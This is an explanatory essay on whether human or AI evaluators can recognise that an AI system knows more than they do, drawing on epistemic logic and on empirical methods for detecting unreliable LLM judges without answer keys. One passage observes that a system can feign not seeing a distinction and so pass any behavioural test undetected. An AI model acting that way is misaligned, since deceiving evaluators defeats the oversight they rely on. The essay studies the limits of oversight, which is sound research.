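|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever knows at least as much as another knows this | no | no | yes |
| Whoever does not know at least as much as another knows this | no | no | yes |
| Whoever knows less than another knows this | no | no | no |
| If an agent knows that another knows at least as much, the other knows it too | yes | yes | yes |
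| If an agent knows that another knows at least as much, this is common knowledge between them | no | yes | yes |

Positive introspection matters only in the last row. An agent's ability to judge its own rank depends on negative introspection, which is also the less plausible assumption about evaluators. The Cornell students and the players of Dunning and Caputo's word puzzles were largely unaware of what they had missed.

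### Pooling information

If two agents have full introspection, their combined information always determines how they rank, even though the weaker agent may not know its rank on its own. Each agent knows whether it knows at least as much as the other. If both do know at least as much as the other, they are equal, and if neither does, they are incomparable. If only one does, that one knows more.

In the three-situation version of the coin example, the agents can also work out from these answers what both coins show. Suppose both coins show heads, so that both agents answer no. Bob had considered it possible that the penny showed tails, but then Alice would have known everything and answered yes. Since she answered no, he learns that the penny shows heads. Alice learns by similar reasoning that the quarter shows heads.

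Without negative introspection, pooling knowledge may not be enough to tell who knows more. In the S4 example with two heads, Alice and Bob can together rule out only TT. Bob knows more in one of the three remaining situations, Alice knows more in another, and they are equal in the third.

To use this result, an evaluator would have to rely on the system's answer, which might be dishonest. Mahran proves that an evaluator can catch a system that claims to see a distinction it misses, provided the evaluator sees the distinction and tests both inputs. But no behavioural test can expose a system that sees a distinction and claims not to, because the system can behave exactly as if it didn't see it.

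The theorems also apply to teams that pool their information. Baltag and Smets add a third person, Charles, who learns only whether the coins match. Suppose again that the coins can't both show tails, and that the penny shows tails and the quarter heads (TH). Charles knows that the coins differ, so he considers HT and TH possible, while Bob considers HH and TH possible. Each knows less than Alice, but together they rule out everything except TH. As a team they know as much as she does, and by the theorem they also know that they do.

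Two weaker evaluators can therefore match a system that neither could match alone, but they can't know more than it does. If each considers possible everything the system does, pooling their information rules out none of those possibilities. A panel can know something the system doesn't only if at least one member already knows something the system doesn't.

Giving both sides the same extra information can close a gap in knowledge but never reverse it. If Bob tells Alice and Charles what the quarter shows, Alice learns nothing and Charles catches up with her. The same would be true of an evaluator and a system given the same reference book, if each could work out everything that followed from it.

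### How this compares with the echo test

After a perfect echo test, an evaluator knows only that the system is at least as sharp as itself. In S5, by contrast, an agent always knows whether it is equal to another. These results don't conflict, because Mahran compares how finely two agents distinguish inputs, while Baltag and Smets compare everything the agents know, including what they know about themselves.

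Suppose a system and its evaluator distinguish exactly the same inputs, but only the system knows this. The system then knows something the evaluator doesn't. The two are equally sharp in Mahran's sense but not equal in Baltag and Smets's.

This also makes the S5 results less useful as a warning. A mathematician marking a pupil's proof may be unable to tell whether the pupil understood the last step. The pupil knows whether he did, so the mathematician doesn't know everything he knows. If both have full introspection, she will be aware of this, but it is no reason to doubt her marking. Nearly every evaluator is ignorant of something a system could know about itself, however weak the system is at the tasks being tested.

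It would be more useful to compare only what the agents know about a particular topic. Baltag and Smets are working on such comparisons, and they acknowledge that it is hard for one agent to know at least as much as another about everything. But Known Superiority doesn't always hold for comparisons limited to one topic. Suppose that only facts about the coins count, and that Bob has seen the quarter while Alice has seen neither coin. Bob knows more about the coins, but if he can't rule out that Alice has secretly looked at both, he doesn't know that he knows more, even with full introspection.

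In the same way, the weaker agent can fail to recognize that the other knows more. If Alice has looked at both coins but Bob thinks she may have seen neither, he doesn't know that she knows something about the coins that he doesn't. Comparisons of competence are similarly narrow, since they concern particular tasks. An evaluator with perfect self-knowledge would therefore still need evidence about what the system knows.

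### Information and skill

The model's main limit is that its agents know every logical consequence of what they know. This is true of all three kinds of knowledge, so giving up introspection doesn't remove the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if knowledge is represented by sets of possible situations in this way, an agent who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, must know the second too.

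The model therefore ranks agents by their information and not by their skill. Two chess players who look at the same board and know the rules have the same information about the position. If they knew everything that followed from it, both would know the best move, and they would rank as equal in the model even if one always won. Similarly, a teacher who reasoned perfectly would know whether a proof had a gap, because the answer follows from the text of the proof and the rules of logic.

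The model fits best when a system has information the evaluator lacks, for example because it has searched documents the evaluator hasn't read. It fits mathematics and programming less well, where the hard part is often working out what follows from the information available.

The negative results apply to real evaluators better than the positive ones. If a perfect reasoner can't tell from certain information that she is the weaker party, we shouldn't expect a less able reasoner with the same information to know it. But the fact that a perfect reasoner can recognise that she is the stronger party gives little reason to think that ordinary evaluators can recognise when they are.

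These models also leave out mistaken beliefs, because nobody can know something false. Baltag and Smets leave illusory superiority to future work. This is psychologists' term for falsely believing that one's own side is more expert, as an overconfident evaluator does.

False beliefs could keep an evaluator from detecting that a system knows more than she does, even if her introspection is perfect. Suppose a teacher is convinced that a proof is sound and that the system that wrote it knows this too. In fact the proof has a gap, and the system knows about it. The only situation the teacher considers possible is one in which she and the system know the same things, so she believes that they are equal. She may be right about what she believes and what she doesn't, but she is wrong about the proof and about what the system knows, and she can't discover either mistake by examining her own beliefs.

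## Why ignorance and competence can both go unrecognised

An evaluator can fail to see her own weakness even if she reasons perfectly and has only true beliefs. She may not know whether a proof has a gap, and be unable to discover by reflection that she doesn't know. In other cases, she may know that the proof is sound but be unable to confirm that she knows it. Both problems concern her view of her own knowledge, so they arise before she compares herself with anyone else.

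### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

The philosopher Kit Fine (2017) distinguishes several kinds of ignorance in *Ignorance of ignorance*. Let $p$ be the claim that the proof has a gap, and let $Kp$ mean that the teacher knows $p$.

- She is ignorant whether $p$ if she knows neither $p$ nor its opposite: $Ip=\neg Kp\wedge\neg K\neg p$.
- She is Rumsfeld ignorant of $p$ if she is ignorant whether $p$ and doesn't know that she is: $Ip\wedge\neg KIp$. The name comes from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".
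- She is second-order ignorant whether $p$ if she doesn't know whether she is ignorant whether $p$: $IIp$.

Fine works with S4 knowledge, so the teacher is a perfect reasoner with positive introspection but not necessarily negative introspection. On these assumptions she can never know that she is second-order ignorant about the gap:

1. Suppose she is not ignorant whether there is a gap. Then she knows the answer, and by positive introspection she knows that she knows it. She therefore knows that she isn't ignorant, so she isn't second-order ignorant.
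2. It follows that if she is second-order ignorant, she is also ignorant whether there is a gap.
3. Now suppose she knows that she is second-order ignorant. She can follow the reasoning so far, so she also knows that she is ignorant whether there is a gap.
4. But then she knows whether she is ignorant, which means that she isn't second-order ignorant. What she was supposed to know is false, and nobody can know something false.

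In S4, second-order ignorance and Rumsfeld ignorance always occur together. Someone who is ignorant can't know that she isn't, because no one can know something false. So if she also doesn't know that she is ignorant, she doesn't know whether she is.

A model with two situations, one where the proof has a gap and one where it is sound, shows that such ignorance is possible. Suppose the teacher always spots a gap when there is one, but never treats failing to spot one as evidence that the proof is sound. She then knows about any gap, but if the proof is sound, she considers both situations possible and doesn't know whether there is a gap. She also can't rule out the situation in which she would know, so she doesn't know that she is ignorant.

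Fine shows that there are only three possibilities. The teacher may know whether there is a gap. She may be ignorant of this and know that she is. Or she may not know whether there is a gap, not know that she is ignorant of it, and so on without end. Fine calls this third condition a "black hole", because the teacher can't know that she is in it.

Fine argues that she can't escape second-order ignorance by listing everything she knows about the proof. Neither "it has a gap" nor "it has no gap" would be on the list, but she could conclude from this that she doesn't know only if she knew the list was complete. If she is second-order ignorant, she can't know that, since it would tell her that she was ignorant.

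The theorem doesn't require the teacher's beliefs to be true. Fine notes that a similar proof works for belief, as long as her beliefs are consistent. The theorem does require positive introspection. If she can know something without knowing that she knows it, she can also know that she is second-order ignorant. With full introspection, the problem never arises, because she knows about all her ignorance.

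### Knowing of a blind spot without naming it

Perhaps the teacher can't know that she has a blind spot about this particular proof, but can know that she has one somewhere. For a finite list of questions, Fine proves that she can't know even this. Suppose she knows that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of three proofs:

1. She must really be second-order ignorant about one of them, say the first. Then she can't rule out a situation in which she knows whether that proof has a gap.
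2. In that situation, by positive introspection, she would still know that she was second-order ignorant about at least one of the three. But it couldn't be the first, and she would know that too. So she would know that she was second-order ignorant about the second or third.
3. Repeating the argument leads to a situation in which she would know that she was second-order ignorant about one particular proof. The theorem rules this out.

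The argument works only if the list is finite. Suppose a reader finds every error in a text but never concludes that there are no more. If there are five errors, she knows that there are at least five, but not whether there are more. She also doesn't know that she is ignorant of this, because she can't rule out a sixth error, and if there were one, she would know that there were more than five. This second-order ignorance is a blind spot. If there is no limit to the number of errors, she has a similar blind spot whatever the number is, so she can know that she has one, although she can't know which. If the text could contain at most 100 errors, she would have no such blind spot when there were 100. She can't rule out that there are 100, so she can't know that she has a blind spot.

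A real test has a finite number of answers, so an evaluator with S4 knowledge can't know that she has a blind spot of this kind about at least one of them. But she can still think it very likely. If an answer key shows that she overlooked errors in earlier tests, she has good reason to expect the same in the next one. The theorem applies only to what a person knows about her own present state, so a colleague can know that she is second-order ignorant, and she can learn afterwards that she was. The participants in Dunning and Caputo's experiments did so when the researchers showed them what they had missed.

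### Replies to Fine

Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, in *We don't know we don't know*, accept that in S4 nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant, but argue that asserting it can still be justified. In their logic, an assertion is justified if there is a proof that it is true. They treat "there is a proof" and "someone knows" as separate notions, linked only by the rule that if there is a proof that something is true, nobody can know it to be false. So there can be a proof that the teacher is second-order ignorant, even though she can't know that she is.

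This helps an outside assessor more than it helps the teacher. The proof belongs to an idealised subject, and *We Don't Know We Don't Know* acknowledges that it would be puzzling if the ignorant person had it too. Separating proof from knowledge gives the teacher no new way to find out about her ignorance, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that Fine's limit is an artefact of his formal system. One of the paper's examples also seems to be a simpler case. The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein says researchers have no idea what strategy the brain uses to process smells, but researchers who say this appear to know that they are ignorant.

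In *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, the logician Jie Fan (2025) examines how much of Fine's account still holds if "know" has a strict and a looser sense. The teacher could then be ignorant and know that she is ignorant in the looser sense but not in the strict one. She would be Rumsfeld ignorant but not second-order ignorant, so the two no longer always occur together. The main theorem still holds, as does its extension to finite lists.

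Some researchers object to another of Fine's results, that every order of ignorance above the first amounts to the same thing. Fan (2023), in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, uses a more general kind of model, which specifies what an agent knows in each situation without requiring the agent to know everything that follows from it. In the published version, Fan (2026) reports that Fine's result doesn't hold in any of the paper's logics. Dropping the assumption of perfect reasoning also blocks Fine's main proof, since the teacher might know that she was second-order ignorant and never conclude that she was ignorant. This is hardly a remedy, though, because the teacher would avoid Fine's conclusion by reasoning less well.

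### Lacking the concept altogether

Fine's teacher at least has the concept of a gap and can ask herself whether there is one, but an evaluator may lack even the concept. Suppose she checks code for security flaws but has never heard of timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long a program takes to run. It never occurs to her to ask whether the code is open to one. Economists and logicians call this unawareness.

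We might try to represent unawareness in the usual models by giving up negative introspection. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this doesn't work. They start from three conditions that unawareness should meet:

- If she is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular thing.
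- If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

Suppose the evaluator is unaware of timing attacks, and call this fact $U$. By the third condition, she is also unaware of $U$. By the first condition, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know $U$. But by the second condition, she never knows $U$, so "she doesn't know $U$" is true in every situation. In a standard model, an agent knows anything that is true in every situation, so she must know that she doesn't know $U$, which is a contradiction. Therefore, in a standard model that meets the three conditions, nobody is unaware of anything.

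Weakening the model slightly doesn't help much. Suppose an agent can fail to know something that is true in every situation, but still knows whatever follows from what she knows. Anything true in every situation follows from any fact, so if she knew even one fact, she would know that she didn't know $U$, and the contradiction would return. An agent who was unaware of one thing would therefore know nothing.

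Second-order ignorance in S4 avoids the contradiction because it does not meet the first condition. A perfect reasoner can prove Fine's theorem, so she knows that she doesn't know that she is second-order ignorant. But someone who had never thought of timing attacks would not think about what she knows or doesn't know about them.

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988) solves the problem by giving the agent, in each situation, a list of the statements she is aware of. As before, she implicitly knows whatever is true in all the situations she considers possible, but she explicitly knows it only if it is also on her list. The evaluator may implicitly know that the code leaks its secret, because this follows from the text she has read and the rules of the programming language, but she doesn't explicitly know it because no statement about timing attacks is on her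 list.

The list can also represent the limits of her reasoning. For example, it might contain only the statements that she could check within an hour. A teacher who has read a long proof may then implicitly know that it has a gap without explicitly knowing it. Two chess players can also have the same implicit knowledge of a position but differ in their explicit knowledge of the best move, which Baltag and Smets's models don't allow. But the model doesn't predict what is on each player's list, so whoever builds it has to decide.

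*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) represents missing concepts in another way, using several collections of situations described in richer or poorer vocabularies. Suppose Zoe can hear the hen in her yard but has never thought of dogs. Her actual situation belongs to a collection described in terms of hens and dogs, but the situations she considers possible belong to one described only in terms of hens. In those situations, "there is a dog" is neither true nor false.

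This blocks the proof by Dekel and colleagues. The statement "Zoe doesn't know that she is unaware of dogs" mentions dogs, so it isn't true in the situations described only in terms of hens. She considers only those situations possible, so she doesn't know that the statement is true. She still reasons perfectly and has full introspection within her own vocabulary. She can correctly list every question about hens that she can't answer, but the list gives her no reason to suspect that she is missing something.

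Unawareness can also mislead Zoe about whether someone knows more than she does. In the original example, she knew that the man at the window knew more. But if she has never thought of dogs, she can compare only what the two of them know about hens. They both know whether there is a hen, so she will conclude that they know the same things. An evaluator who lacks a system's concepts could likewise find no difference between the system's knowledge and her own.

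Basic awareness models cannot express the thought "there is something I have never thought of". *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) extends them so that an agent can think this and even know it. An evaluator who knows in general terms that she lacks some concepts has a reason to consult others, but she may still not know what to ask them.

### Margins for error

The examples so far all involve people failing to recognise their ignorance. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people can also fail to recognise their knowledge, because they can't always tell similar cases apart. In his example, a man looking at a distant tree can tell that it is taller than a person, but can't judge its height to the nearest inch. Williamson argues that the man can know something about the height only if it would still be true had the tree been very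 slightly taller or shorter, a requirement called a margin for error.

Suppose an evaluator reads ten answers and judges roughly how many are right, but can't tell any score from the ones next to it. If the true score is 7, she considers 6, 7 and 8 possible, so she knows that the score is from 6 to 8. She would not know this if the score were 6, because she would then consider 5 possible, or if it were 8, because she would then consider 9 possible. Since she can't rule out 6 or 8, she doesn't know that she knows the score is in that range.

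Suppose an evaluator knows that a test score is between 6 and 8. If her evidence makes 6, 7 and 8 equally likely, the probability that she knows this is only one in three. In *Improbable Knowing* (2011), Williamson argues that people can know things even when it is almost certain, on their own evidence, that they don't. Extending the example to three tests shows how. Suppose she judges each test in the same way, and the true scores are 7, 4 and 6. She knows that the first score is between 6 and 8, the second between 3 and 5, and the third between 5 and 7. She considers 27 combinations of scores possible, but she knows all three of these facts in only one of them. With ten tests, she would have the corresponding knowledge in only one of 59,049 combinations.

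Someone could object that the example assumes that positive introspection fails, but Williamson also gives an argument that starts by accepting the principle. Applied to the evaluator, the argument assumes that the true score is 7 and that she knows the limits of her judgement. So for every $n$, she knows that if the score is $n+1$, she doesn't know that it isn't $n$.

1. She knows that the score isn't 0, because some of the answers are obviously right.
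2. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows that if the score were 1, she wouldn't know that it wasn't 0. She concludes that the score isn't 1.
4. By the same reasoning she concludes that it isn't 2, then that it isn't 3, and eventually that it isn't 7. But it is 7, so she can't know that it isn't.

At least one assumption must be false. Williamson thinks people know they have limits of this kind and can draw such simple conclusions, so he rejects positive introspection.

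Suppose the evaluator needs to know whether the system reached a pass mark of 6. The table shows what she knows at each score near 6.

| True score | Scores she considers possible | Does she know whether the system passed? | Does she know whether she is ignorant about this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes, it failed | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | yes, it failed | no |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | no | no |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | no | no |
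| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | yes, it passed | no |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | yes, it passed | yes |

If the score is 7, the evaluator knows that the system passed, but she can't confirm that she knows, because as far as she can tell, the score might be 6, and then she wouldn't know. If the score is 6, she doesn't know whether the system passed, but she can't confirm that she doesn't know, because the score might be 7.

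The problem is limited to scores near the pass mark. At a score of 8, the evaluator knows that the system passed and knows that she knows it. Knowing that she knows takes a wider margin than knowing, and each further level takes another point, so at 8 she doesn't know that she knows that she knows. An evaluator who can't confirm her verdict therefore isn't necessarily incompetent, because the case may just be close.

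The table also shows that Fine's theorem depends on positive introspection. At a score of 5, the evaluator considers 4, 5 and 6 possible, and at none of these would she know whether she was ignorant about the result. So she knows that she is second-order ignorant, which is impossible in S4. At a score of 7, she knows whether the system passed but is still second-order ignorant, which S4 also rules out.

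### Does knowing imply knowing that one knows?

Many philosophers are reluctant to give up positive introspection. One reason is that it would sound very odd for an evaluator to say, "The system passed, but I don't know whether I know that." In *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*, Carter (2018) examines a more developed defence based on the idea of normal conditions and names Greco (2014) as a notable proponent.

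Such a defence can work by treating knowledge like a thermometer reading, which indicates the temperature if, under normal conditions, it occurs only at that temperature. Suppose that a score looks like 7 to the evaluator, and that under normal conditions her impression is never more than one point out. She then knows that the score is between 6 and 8. She knows this in every normal situation in which the score looks like 7 to her, so on this account she also knows that she knows it.

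The defence drops the requirement that knowledge have a margin for error. Suppose the score looks like 7 to her but is really 6. On this account she knows that it isn't 5, even though 5 is next to the true score. Williamson assumed that this was impossible, so the third step of his argument fails. Whether this is a good reply depends on whether people can know something that is only just true.

Carter raises a different objection, that the defence needs an implausible assumption. The assumption is roughly that if something is normally the case, then it is normally the case that it is normally the case. Carter argues that without it, we should expect cases in which someone knows something without knowing that she knows it. The assumption could fail because what is normal may vary from one situation to another. Even if the evaluator's impressions are normally at most one point out, there may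 be normal situations in which errors of two points would also count as normal.

Williamson also argues that people can't always tell their own impressions apart. If the evaluator can't always distinguish a score that looks like 7 from one that looks slightly higher, a similar argument applies to her knowledge of how the score looks. This is less of a problem for a language model that prints its estimate, because anyone can read the number exactly. But a reader can't tell from the number whether the conditions were normal.

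This is a serious limitation when the evaluated system is stronger than the evaluator. Judges tend to pass a larger share of a stronger system's wrong answers, so what is normal for a judge with one system may not be normal with the next. If a score of 7 looks the same to the evaluator for both systems, she will be equally ready to say she knows that each one passed, though she may know it only of the first. So even if the defenders of positive introspection are right and a competent evaluator knows that she is competent, an incompetent one could be just as sure that she is competent too. If Williamson is right, even a competent evaluator may be unable to know that she is competent.

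## Detecting a weak evaluator from disagreement, without correct answers

An evaluator who can't find her errors by reflection may still learn of them from another evaluator. If two evaluators give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate a group of evaluators can be. If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

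### An alarm that needs no answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that sounds if no possible answer key would make all the judges as accurate as the user requires.

Suppose judges A and B mark the same ten answers right or wrong and disagree on four. On each of those four, exactly one judge is wrong. Let $a$ be the number on which A is wrong, so that B is wrong on the other $4-a$. On the remaining six they are right or wrong together, and $s$ is the number on which both are wrong. Their errors are then

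$$e_A=a+s,\qquad e_B=4-a+s,\qquad 0\le a\le 4,\quad 0\le s\le 6.$$

Together the two judges made $4+2s$ errors, which is at least four. A 90% requirement allows each judge one error, or two in all, so no values of $a$ and $s$ satisfy it and the alarm sounds. An 80% requirement allows each judge two errors. Both judges could meet it if $a=2$ and $s=0$, so the alarm stays silent. In general, if two judges disagree on a share $d$ of the answers, the alarm sounds for any requirement above $1-d/2$.

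This search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities is an integer linear programme. If every answer has a right verdict, the search can't produce a false alarm, because if both judges met the requirement, their true numbers of errors would be among the solutions. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an alarm could also mean that the test has no sound answer key.

Both judges can be inaccurate without setting off the alarm. If they pass all ten answers and five are wrong, each judge is only 50% accurate, but they never disagree, so the alarm stays silent even if the required accuracy is 100%. The same is true of any two judges that share every error, and language models share many of their errors.

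When the alarm sounds, it doesn't identify which judge is at fault. The four disputed errors could all be A's, all be B's, or be divided between them. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which doesn't show what is burning. They recommend panels large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. But every member has to meet the requirement, so one bad judge can set off the alarm even if the others are good.

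### More than two grades

The calculation takes more steps when graders choose among several grades. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates it with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders decide whether model A gave the better answer, model B did, or the two tied. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the majority vote of the benchmark's authors. Each grader must be right more than half the time on each of the three grades.

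1. Count each grader's grades. The authors preferred model A 5 times and model B 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3.
2. Assume a composition for the answer key, such as 8 wins for model A, 9 for model B and 8 ties. There are 351 possible compositions.
3. Work out how many grades each grader could have got right. GPT-4 called only three ties, so it could be right about at most three of the eight, which is too few.
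4. Repeat this for every composition. If at least one grader falls short each time, the alarm sounds.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm does sound. In his follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), he says that any requirement above about 46% would set it off. But the published counts contradict this. If GPT-4's grades were all correct, both graders would be above 50% on every grade, because the authors agreed with 3 of GPT-4's 4 wins for model A, 10 of its 18 for model B and all 3 of its ties. If the correct grades were instead 6 wins for model A, 15 for model B and 4 ties, both graders could reach two-thirds on every grade. No answer key lets both exceed two-thirds on every grade, so the alarm should sound only for requirements above that level.

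The mistake is in the calculation, not the logic, but it shows that the guarantee against false alarms holds only if the program that runs the search is correct. A correct alarm set at 50% would also have missed real failures. Judged by the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 was right about only one of seven ties, and the authors were right about only one of four wins for model A.

These steps use only each grader's totals, which can hide disagreement. If judges A and B in the first example had each passed seven of the ten answers, their totals would be consistent with both being perfect. Only comparing their verdicts answer by answer would reveal the four disputes. Corrada-Emmanuel also describes this stricter version, but the MT-Bench example doesn't use it.

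The same arithmetic applies to people. MT-Bench's human graders agreed with one another about 80% of the time, and two graders who agree that often can't both be more than 90% accurate. A human-written answer key may therefore contain errors too, and Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the key as one more grader.

### A judge that contradicts itself

A single judge can also disagree with itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. For every question, a judge compared all 15 pairs of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, and so gave 30 verdicts. The researchers measured two kinds of inconsistency:

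- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the answers swap places.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first fits no ranking.

In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows five of the 13 judges.

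| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

If the six answers have a true ranking, a perfect judge's verdicts would all match it, so the second measure gives the fewest errors a judge could have made. On the average hard question, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have given at least 4.1 wrong verdicts out of 30, and Llama-3.1-8B nearly nine. But the second measure adds little to the first, because every unstable pair requires at least one changed verdict, and these changes account for about 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1.

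The true number of errors can be much higher than the minimum, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer, or calls every pair a tie, is perfectly consistent. Still, among the 13 judges, the less consistent ones were mostly less accurate. The rank correlation between instability and error rate was 0.89 on questions with known preferences and 0.80 on a separate test with deliberately misleading answers.

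An evaluator could therefore run this test on itself and on the system it evaluates, and treat a large difference as weak evidence about which is the better judge. The evidence is weak because Qwen3-4B, a very small model, contradicted itself less often than GPT-5-Chat. Judges can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, because they can apply bad criteria consistently. Instability fell by 16% when Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair.

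The rise in inconsistency from the easy set to the hard one is also ambiguous. An evaluator that contradicted itself more on a new system's answers might be missing real differences, or the answers might be almost equally good. Twenty graduate students also gave inconsistent preferences on 33% of the hard pairs, but different students saw the two orders, so this figure measures disagreement between people.

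Researchers first proposed similar checks for the evaluated system. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in decisions that people can't easily grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his criminal record. GPT-4 also predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can't get worse.

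A person can therefore catch a mistake in a far more capable system. A chess player who notices that an engine's evaluations contradict each other knows that at least one of them is wrong, even though she would lose to the engine.

### Asking a judge to prove that it knows

Another approach is to question the judge. In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) assumes that the right label for an item follows from a list of yes-or-no criteria and a rule for combining them. For example, a chatbot's reply might count as acceptable only if it is complete, correct and in the right language.

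The judge labels an item and then produces a similar item meant to have the same label. A verifier picks one of two checks at random. One tests whether both items give the same results on the list of criteria. The other tests whether the parts of the original that produce those results have counterparts in the new item. The judge succeeds on an item if it passes several rounds, and its success rate over many items indicates how far to trust it. According to de Wynter's proof, a judge that can't determine the right label has a one in four chance of passing each round, or one in 64 of passing three.

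That figure looks too low. The proof is about a judge that can prepare for one check but not the other. Since the two checks are equally likely, such a judge should pass each round half the time and all three rounds one time in eight. The proof includes another factor of one half without a clear reason.

A more serious problem is that both checks concern the criteria, and neither tests whether the judge combines them correctly. In de Wynter's first experiment, the items were strings of ones and zeros. A decision tree, a simple kind of machine-learning model, succeeded on every item but labelled only 62% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 99.8% correctly but succeeded on only 81%.

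The verifier must also be able to apply the criteria. If one criterion is that the reply is correct, the verifier needs the ability that is in doubt. If all the criteria are easy to check and the user knows how to combine them, she can label the items herself and doesn't need the judge.

The second experiment shows the first of these difficulties. Judges decided whether chatbot replies in West Frisian met six criteria, including correctness. GPT-4.1 served as both judge and verifier, with different prompts, so it could miss the same error in both roles. The procedure uses no labels, but de Wynter had chosen the prompts by testing them on labelled examples.

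The success rate was informative in this case. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 86% to 88% of the replies and labelled 76% correctly. With criteria written for a different task, it succeeded on about 1%, and its labels were no better than guesses. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which has no known proficiency in West Frisian, succeeded on about 35% with the right criteria.

### Choosing judges by how well they agree

People often choose a judge because it agrees with judges they already trust. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five models scored the coach's responses for seven qualities, including correctness and safety. Three judges were small enough to run on local computers. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were larger commercial models that served as the reference.

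A local judge passed the test for a quality if its correlation with the two commercial judges was not detectably lower than their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it passed for six of the seven qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B for only one. But the standard was low, because the commercial judges' correlation with each other was only 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the quality.

The judges also flagged responses that contained invented claims. The two commercial judges disagreed about 78 of 400 responses, so by Corrada-Emmanuel's arithmetic they can't both have been more than about 90% accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that no other judge flagged, and the others each had at most 15 such flags.

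DeShong and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors that the other four judges missed or raised false alarms, because no expert has graded the responses. Any procedure that chooses judges by agreement has this weakness. It can't distinguish a judge that catches more errors than the rest from one that makes more mistakes, so it may reject the better judge. Repeatable scores don't show that a judge is accurate either. DeShong and colleagues cite Tiwari (2026), in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

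A simpler and more revealing check used 35 responses from one version of the coach that ran on until they hit the length limit. Nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the same model's other responses. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98 and the other responses 0.99. Such responses are obviously defective, so this result counts against Granite-4.2-30B regardless of the other judges' scores.

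### Can disagreement rank an evaluator and a system?

An alarm compares judges with a standard the user has chosen, not with the evaluated system. Even if it shows that one of two judges is less than 90% accurate, both may be better than a system that is right 60% of the time. Both may also be far worse than the system when the alarm does not go off.

One could instead treat the evaluator and the system as the disagreeing pair. Suppose both answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and differ on four. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those four, so they can't both be 90% accurate, but the evaluator can't tell from this which of them is better. It already believed there were mistakes when it marked four of the system's answers wrong, so it learns nothing new.

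A third party can break this symmetry, given a strong assumption. Let the evaluator, the system and a third model be right with probabilities $p_E$, $p_S$ and $p_T$, and suppose that their errors are independent. The evaluator and the third model agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ET}=p_Ep_T+(1-p_E)(1-p_T),$$

which gives $2A_{ET}-1=(2p_E-1)(2p_T-1)$. The same holds for the system, and dividing one equation by the other gives

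$$\frac{2p_E-1}{2p_S-1}=\frac{2A_{ET}-1}{2A_{ST}-1}.$$

So if all three models do better than chance, whichever of the evaluator and the system agrees more often with the third model is more accurate, even if the third model is the weakest. Suppose the system agrees with the third model 66% of the time, the evaluator agrees with the third model 62% of the time, and the evaluator and system agree with each other 74% of the time. The three equations give accuracies of 90% for the system, 80% for the evaluator and 70% for the third model. Assuming that all three beat chance rules out the equations' other solution, which is 10%, 20% and 30%.

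This method lets an evaluator discover that it is weaker without an answer key, but only if the models' errors are independent. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, while the evaluator and the third model are each right 70% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes. They always agree with each other, and if the system's errors are unrelated to theirs, it agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same equations then estimate the evaluator's accuracy at 100% and the system's at 66%.

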